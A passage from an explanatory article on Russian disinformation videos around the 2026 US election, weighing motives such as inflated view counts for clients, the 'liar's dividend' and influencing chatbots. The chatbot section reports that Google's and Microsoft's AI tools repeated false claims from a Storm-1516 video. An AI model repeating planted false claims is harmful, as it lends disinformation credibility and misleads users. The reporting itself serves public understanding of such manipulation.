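The best evidence for this motive comes from a different Russian operation. In 2024, journalists obtained internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company behind Doppelgänger. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that year that the company had exaggerated its achievements and treated exposure by Western journalists and governments as proof of success. James Pamment and Darejan Tsurtsumia reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 study of the leak for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency.

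If Matryoshka's operators also answer to a client, that would help explain the inflated view counts. Two hundred thousand views without likes or reposts would not convince many voters, but they would look good in a monthly report to the client. This is an inference, since no leaked report or contract from Matryoshka seems to have become public. The operators might equally have inflated the counts to get fact-checkers' attention.

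#### To make people doubt real videos

If voters know that fakes are common, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as another fake. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it on more than 15,000 Americans in a study published in 2025. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but mostly not when people had seen a video of it.

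Fake videos may make people less certain in general. In a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 people in Britain, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick found that a political deepfake was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to deceive them. That uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media. The celebrity videos could have had the same effect, but it would be small because so few people watched them. No politician is known to have cited the videos to dismiss a genuine clip, and no public evidence shows that the operators had this aim.

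#### To influence chatbots

A fake can also reach people who never saw the original post. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from the Storm-1516 video about Talarico, according to Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Brandt, who used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that a chatbot can give a false story more credibility than any social media post could.

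The Brennan Center had found that chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories. Both findings could be true, since fact-checkers have had years to write about familiar conspiracy theories but only hours or days to respond to a new accusation. No chatbot is known to have repeated a claim from the celebrity videos. By October, most of what had been written about the videos was fact-checks and news reports, so a chatbot asked about them would probably have based its answer on those.

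### Has anyone assessed the effect since the election?

As of early December, there seems to be no public assessment of whether foreign influence affected the 2026 results. The Stochastic Parrot compared 18 reports in October, before the vote, and described the evidence of any measurable effect on a vote, poll or race as "unresolved".

If the intelligence agencies produce an assessment of the election, it may not cover whether the videos changed votes. In their January 2017 report on the 2016 election, they described Russia's campaign in detail but explicitly made no judgement about its effect on the outcome. Agencies can study what foreign governments do, but it isn't their job to work out why Americans voted as they did. The public may also have to wait for any assessment, since the government didn't release the one on the 2022 midterms until December 2023, more than a year after the vote.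 That assessment concluded that Russia had tried to denigrate the Democratic Party, probably in part to weaken American support for Ukraine.

Academic researchers could do better if they had the data. Eady and colleagues were able to link people's survey answers to their Twitter feeds because Twitter then gave researchers relatively open access. X has since made that access much more expensive and restricted. Their study of the 2016 election also took more than six years to appear. Because the audience for these videos was so small, even a large survey would probably include hardly anyone who had seen the fake Julia Roberts video.
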